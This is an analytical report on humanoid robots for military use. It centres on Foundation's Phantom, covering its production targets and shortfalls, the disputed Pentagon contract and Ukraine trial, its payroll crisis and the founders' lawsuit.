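One argument for humanoid soldiers is that people fight in buildings with stairs, doors and narrow corridors, and use tools and weapons made for human hands. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that better humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships because they could combine walking, climbing and handling things. Entering such places first is also dangerous, and Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, said that a robot can become "expendable" if losing it saves a person's life.

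Other robots can do much of this already. A robot dog can climb stairs, and Boston Dynamics sells an arm that lets its Spot model open doors. A small drone can fly through a window and look around. Chou said that for simple reconnaissance and supply missions, robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers. Humanoids therefore have an advantage only in jobs that need human reach and two capable hands, and hands are one of the hardest parts to build.

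Fankhauser said that today's commercial humanoids could barely pack goods in a warehouse, let alone open a door. Robert Griffin, the humanoid researcher in Florida, gave a harder example from combat, in which a robot has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and find its way through an unfamiliar interior. A robot can practise each movement, but a real building may require a combination it has never tried. Griffin also pointed out that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. An enemy would have good reason to try such tricks, a problem that robots in a car plant don't face.

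Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic about humanoids' hands. He co-founded iRobot, whose PackBot helped American troops dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. He now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in other designs. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Companies train humanoids largely on video, which shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. Soldiers often work by touch, as when they change a magazine in the dark or tighten a tourniquet under clothing.

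Brooks also warned that a full-sized walking robot can badly hurt someone if it falls, and advised staying at least three metres away. Troops clearing a corridor with a humanoid could not keep that distance. The risk would matter less if the robot went in alone, the use Pathak emphasises most.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of what armies want from land robots, because its forces are short of soldiers and will try almost anything that saves lives. They have mostly chosen ground robots, which are uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that these had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to the country for trials.

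The vehicles bring supplies forward and carry wounded soldiers back, and some fight. In 2025, a Ukrainian unit used a ground robot with a heavy machine gun to hold a position for 45 days, pulling it back about every two days for maintenance and fresh batteries. Zelensky said drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry.

A humanoid would be badly suited to that 45-day job. It usually needs power to remain standing, while a tracked robot can switch off its motors and stay where it is. A humanoid is also taller and easier to see, and it can fall over. Griffin said battery life is a problem "plaguing every humanoid company". Even the six hours Foundation hopes for would be short for guarding a trench.

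If the United States wanted to close a gap with China on land soon, it could buy thousands of robotic ground vehicles of a kind Ukraine has already tested in combat. But the Ukrainian front has long stretches of open fields and trenches, and fighting inside tall buildings could be different. These vehicles have trouble with stairs and closed doors, so Ukraine's experience is less relevant to clearing buildings, the job Pathak has in mind.

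In 2025, the US Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with possible roles in reconnaissance, clearing obstacles and urban combat. Up to ten finalists were due to test their robots with military experts in 2026, and as much as $1.25 million was available for follow-on contracts. That money is enough to pay for experiments, but it would buy only four Phantoms at the listed defense price.

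### Forecasts and the 2026 demonstrations

Several forecasts put useful combat humanoids in the first half of the 2030s. The Xi'an researchers assumed five to ten years from 2025. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters in 2026 that humanoids were not practical battlefield systems but "could very well be" in five to ten years, and Fankhauser suggested the same range. Their agreement is weak evidence, because "five to ten years" is a common answer when nobody can calculate a date. Brooks predicts more specifically that robot hands usable in practice will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

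Humanoids' walking and running have improved faster than a cautious forecaster would have expected. In October 2024, the USCC staff found no general-purpose autonomous humanoid that was a viable product for any purpose, and noted that robots were slower than people at fairly simple tasks. In August 2026, some humanoids at the World Humanoid Robot Games ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. Others stumbled, and Reuters still described humanoids as power-hungry and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Even so, the progress is a reason to shorten any estimate that walking and running would hold humanoids back for another decade.

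The same demonstrations provide much less evidence about hands, because running, crawling and punching need balance and strong joints but not fine control of the fingers. Loading a missile would be a better test, but AVIC's staff were only describing what their robot was meant to do. Nothing China showed in 2026 contradicts Brooks's forecast, though it could still prove wrong, especially if companies find a good way to collect data on touch.

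If good robotic hands are still years away, a large order for today's humanoids would leave the United States military with thousands of robots that cannot do the job it bought them for. Factories, trained engineers and a supply of magnets would still be useful when better designs arrived, and China is well ahead in manufacturing and magnets.

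## Rebuilding American manufacturing: the pitch and Foundation's record

Pathak's case covers manufacturing as well as war. Foundation would build its robots in the United States, and they would do jobs that American factories and military bases struggle to fill. If that worked, the country could benefit from buying the robots even if none ever fought.

### Robots as a labor supply

Pathak told Sacra that Foundation's mission was to build machines that "can automate all kinds of labor", including work in logistics, manufacturing, defense and security. He told Koetsier that the Defense Department finds it very difficult to recruit people to inspect drones, and that this can leave military logistics dangerously understaffed.

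Pathak also makes a moral case for robot labor. Many American goods are cheap because companies moved the work to countries such as China and India, where, he says, people earn less than a living wage. He calls this "corporate slavery" and thinks "infinite labor" from robots would end it. But robots that took over the work would also take away those workers' pay, and Pathak did not tell Koetsier what would replace it. The argument is stronger for jobs that nobody wants, and Foundation pitched Phantom to factory managers for such jobs.

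Some people in the industry expect similar demand without any military customer. In *Trump's tariffs are the 'No. 1 topic'*, O'Brien (2025) quoted Al Makke, an engineering director at the German parts maker Schaeffler. Makke said tariffs could bring production back to the United States, where labor is scarce and expensive, and so push companies towards automation, including humanoids. Schaeffler would benefit from this demand because it sells components to robot makers, but it was also starting to use an Agility Robotics humanoid in one of its American plants.

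Pathak told Koetsier that workers did most of Foundation's assembly by hand and would continue to do so through 2026, because a company that automates too early builds its wrong assumptions into the machinery. That is a sensible lesson from Tesla, where Foundation's head of manufacturing used to work. But with manual assembly, Foundation would need to hire many factory workers to expand rapidly, and Pathak says American manufacturers cannot find them.

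Foundation Future Industries uses some foreign parts in its robots, though it describes the MK-2 as "designed and built in America". In 2025 the company ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan to build 100 robots, according to Focal News. South Korea is an American ally, so this is less risky than relying on China, but final assembly in San Francisco does little to rebuild an American network of parts makers like the one China already has.

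### What Pathak shares with other defense start-ups

American defense start-ups and their investors have made related arguments for several years. In 2022 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, published *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*. The paper argued that software increasingly decides wars and that the traditional contractors are bad at making it. It also criticized the Pentagon's practice of paying a contractor's costs plus a profit, which gives the contractor little reason to work quickly or keep costs down. Anduril's alternative is to develop products with its own money and sell them finished.

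The same year, Katherine Boyle of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argued more broadly in *Building American Dynamism* that start-ups should take on national problems that government had failed to solve, such as those in housing, education and manufacturing as well as defense. In *The Defense Reformation* (2024), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, focused on the separation of military from civilian industry. Sankar recalled that Chrysler once made missiles as well as cars. By Sankar's count, companies that specialize in defense received 6% of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86% now.

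Pathak shares Anduril's and Sankar's alarm about China and their belief that a young company can do what the established contractors cannot. Foundation's dual-use plan is close to what Sankar recommends, since factory orders would help pay for a military product. The main difference is that Anduril and Sankar want to change how the Pentagon buys weapons in general, while Pathak mostly argues for one kind of machine, which he also presents as the answer to the labor shortage.

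Foundry Robotics, a start-up in Emeryville, California, has a different solution to the same shortage. Nexithon Technologies' *Foundry Robotics' $100M Bet* (2026) describes a factory in which fixed robotic cells fasten, wire and inspect drones and other hardware, and can switch from one product to another. Foundry argues that companies can now design defense equipment quickly but cannot assemble it quickly. If Foundry is right, these cells could speed up production without legs or human-like hands. In October 2026 Foundry announced that it had raised $100 million, several times what Foundation has raised in total.

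Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, worries about what this kind of investment does to armed forces. In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, Schwarz argues that venture capital depends on very fast growth and persuasive stories about the future, and that these habits are spreading into military thinking. In a 2024 paper for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, Michael Brenes and William Hartung warned that investors looking for quick returns would push the Pentagon to buy technology before anyone had shown that it worked.

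The investors' best reply is that they take the risk. If Anduril spends its own money on a drone that fails, its shareholders lose, whereas under a cost-plus contract the taxpayer pays for the failure. According to The Next Web, venture capital investment in start-ups that sell mainly to armed forces reached a record $49.1 billion in 2025, nearly double the year before.

Foundation's experience gives each side some support. Its public claims went well beyond what it had achieved with its robots, as Schwarz would predict. But investors did not simply believe them. Foundation spent most of 2026 trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $3 billion valuation, and Faisal reported in December that Pathak was still looking for money. The government has not lost much either, because it has not placed a large order. Foundation's staff and suppliers are among those still waiting for money,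 and the investors do not mention them in their reply.

### Targets and output

In November 2025 Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation would have made more than 40 robots by the end of the year and had "a decent shot" at 10,000 in 2026, followed by 40,000 in 2027. He expected to make a couple of hundred in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps 1,000 in the second, and about 5,000 in each of the third and fourth. He admitted this was "exceptionally hard". By April 2026 the plan had slipped, and Pathak told Semafor, in *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year."

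By September 2026 Foundation had deployed only about ten robots, a figure that Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026) also gave. Foundation has probably built more than that, since companies usually keep some robots for testing. But even if it had built 100, it would have been at 1% of the year's target with less than four months left.

The shortfall also affected Foundation's income. Pathak's forecast of $1 billion a year assumed that the company would lease out 10,000 robots at $100,000 a year each. At that rate, ten robots would bring in $1 million a year.

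Paying for parts was another obstacle. If the Baro order covered all 100 robots, it works out at $22,000 per robot. At that price, components from Baro alone would have cost $220 million for 10,000 robots, about ten times the roughly $21 million that The Next Web says Foundation has raised. Even with bulk discounts, Foundation would have needed far more investment or large advance payments from customers.

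A simpler machine can be easier to mass-produce. The Next Web reports that ARX Robotics, a European company that raised €31 million for its ground robots, is scaling up to 1,800 vehicles a year at a new British plant.

Foundation's founders have since talked about moving to a larger space and making 5,000 robots in 2027, an eighth of the earlier target for that year. The table shows how long it would take, at different production rates, to make the 100,000 robots Pathak wants for the US military and the half a million at which he expects the price to fall below $20,000.

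| Robots built per year | Time to build 100,000 | Time to build 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, the latest plan for 2027 | 20 years | 100 years |
| 30,000, Foundation's long-term target | just over 3 years | about 17 years |
| 50,000, more than Foundation has planned for any year | 2 years | 10 years |

If Foundation built 5,000 robots a year, the force would never reach 100,000. Pathak wants each robot to last six to eight years, so within eight years new robots would only replace worn-out ones, and the total would level off at 40,000 at most. Keeping 100,000 in service would take at least 12,500 new robots a year, not counting combat losses.

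The price is just as uncertain. A force of 100,000 robots would cost $2 billion, instead of $30 billion, only if the price per robot fell to $20,000. Pathak says reaching that price would take half a million robots, so a military order of 100,000 would not be enough. Factories and other customers would have to buy the other 400,000 first, and no large civilian market exists yet. Leasing would not solve the problem either, because at the current $100,000 a year each, 100,000 robots would cost $10 billion annually.

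### The $24 million contract

In April 2026 Fox Business reported that Foundation had "recently secured" a $24 million Pentagon contract for its Phantom robots. The Next Web described the money as several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. In November, Focal News reported that federal spending records contained no such award to Foundation. The records listed four contracts for its subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics, worth $3.22 million in total, or about 13% of the $24 million.

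CNBC's sources also say the contracts came with Boardwalk, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). That explains the $3.22 million but not the other roughly $21 million.

The larger number probably comes from a contract awarded to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), Boardwalk's research partner, not Foundation. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an August 2025 award to IHMC from the Office of Naval Research, worth up to $24,817,299, for a humanoid for "urban outdoor operations". The naval office also helps fund an IHMC humanoid called Alex, according to NewsRadio 92.3's *IHMC Recognized for Excellence in Humanoid Robotics* (2025), and CNBC reported that Foundation built the MK-1 on Boardwalk's version of Alex.

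The match is close but not certain. In February 2026, six months after IHMC received its contract, eWeek reported that Foundation had military contracts worth "at least $18 million". Foundation may have added up awards differently or counted work it expected to receive.

Boardwalk could also have received part of IHMC's award as a subcontractor, which would not appear among its direct contracts. The Defense Department's overall goal is for small businesses to receive 30% of subcontracted work. Even 30% of the entire award would be about $7.4 million, which with Boardwalk's own four contracts comes to less than $11 million.

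If the $24 million is IHMC's, Senator Warren's complaint about favouritism is weaker for that sum, because IHMC won it in an open competition. But Foundation's contract would also be far less impressive than the one Pathak and Eric Trump promoted on television. These awards all pay for research, so they don't show that the Pentagon has decided to buy Phantoms in large numbers. By comparison, the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion in March 2026.

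### Whether Phantom went to Ukraine

Foundation announced in February 2026 that it had sent two robots to Ukraine to test supply runs and reconnaissance. The company described this as the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Pathak told CNBC that the tests had proved the MK-1 could collect supplies in places where soldiers now have to risk their lives.

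Others dispute that the tests took place. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the Foundation team, told Focal News that they never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense-technology organisation, confirmed there had been no demonstrations. In a later email, LeBlanc said he had not meant to imply that Foundation had given one there.

This is strong evidence against the company's account. Brave1 might not know about an informal trial with a single army unit, but Smith was travelling with the team. LeBlanc's email is also credible, because Focal News published it eleven days before his dismissal, when he had no obvious reason to embarrass the company. The Ukraine test therefore should not count as evidence that Phantom works near a front line. The claim that lessons from Ukraine shaped the MK-2 is also in doubt, though the MK-1's battery and waterproofing problems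 could have shown up anywhere.

The MK-1 also struggled at a demonstration in San Francisco in July 2026, where it tried to load mortar shells and had not succeeded after 15 minutes. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects. Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot company, saw a video of the mortar demonstration and asked why anyone would use a humanoid instead of an automatic turret. Russia already has a similar system, Kurier, which loads and fires mortars without human input, according to The Next Web.

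The Ukraine announcement resembles the 2024 dispute over General Motors, when Foundation told investors about a $300 million order that the car maker said did not exist. LeBlanc eventually conceded the point in both cases. As chief executive, Pathak bears much of the responsibility for what Foundation tells the public, but he was not the only founder involved in these claims. Anyone considering a large order would do well to ask for test results from the military units or customers involved.

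### The cash shortage and the founders' dispute

Foundation began running out of money in the summer of 2026. In August, employees waited about two days for their pay until an existing investor provided a short-term loan, according to CNBC. The company then missed its October 30 payroll. *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November the company told staff their health insurance had ended, retroactively to October. Foundation blamed Rippling, which administered the benefits, while Rippling pointed to the obligations of clients that cannot meet payroll. Foundation later paid a month of back wages but missed the November payroll for most workers.

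Pathak is counting on investment from Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate that has business ties to the Trump Organization. *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (Jeans, 2026) quotes a November 8 email in which Pathak told staff that the missed pay was "a timing issue, not an existential one". Base confirmed only that it was considering an investment. Pathak says Base's chairman sees humanoids as a way to ease labor shortages across its businesses, and that the deal would include a joint venture to supply aluminium and lithium for the robots. Base's interest is in Foundation's industrial pitch more than its robot soldiers, and the deal would make Foundation more dependent on a foreign partner.

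The shortage led to a dispute between the founders. In 2025, when Pathak was Foundation's only board member, the company lent him $4.6 million. LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the shortage. Pathak told staff that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation". He has also said he put his own money into Foundation and takes only a nominal salary.

The loan equals more than a fifth of the roughly $21 million that Foundation has reportedly raised, and the company had that much less cash while it was outstanding. But how much Pathak put into the company is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether he was a net drain on its finances.

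Foundation dismissed LeBlanc on November 25, and he sued the company and Pathak the following week. LeBlanc alleges that they fired him for raising concerns about the loan and the missed payrolls, owe him wages and defamed him. He also alleges that Pathak misled investors about the loan, although existing investors reportedly knew of it. According to the complaint, Foundation owes suppliers and other creditors around $7 million. These allegations are unproved.

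Foundation responds that it dismissed LeBlanc for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct", and that it is confident of its defense. According to Business Insider, the dismissal letter accused LeBlanc of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but did not name a specific incident. LeBlanc denies the accusation, which is also unproved. A year earlier, Pathak had told Koetsier that LeBlanc handled nearly all of the company's sales and marketing, so his departure also leaves a gap there.

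According to LeBlanc's complaint, Foundation also owes suppliers money. One supplier, Baro, sued Foundation in August 2026 for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, more than half the value of the original order. A company that falls behind on payments may have to pay new suppliers in advance, which would make expansion even harder.

In December, Foundation added two directors, including the head of its largest investor, Vosht Capital. This addressed one complaint from potential investors, that the board had only one member. The company says it still needs to hire a permanent finance chief, appoint independent directors and complete a financial plan for 2027.

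Base's $150 million would cover the reported debts many times over, but it would not go far towards paying for mass production. Spread over 5,000 robots, it is $30,000 each, only $8,000 more than the cost of the Baro parts for each of the first 100 robots. Pathak says the MK-2's parts cost half as much as the MK-1's, but Foundation would also have to pay for a factory, its workers and the robots' upkeep before most of the lease income arrived.
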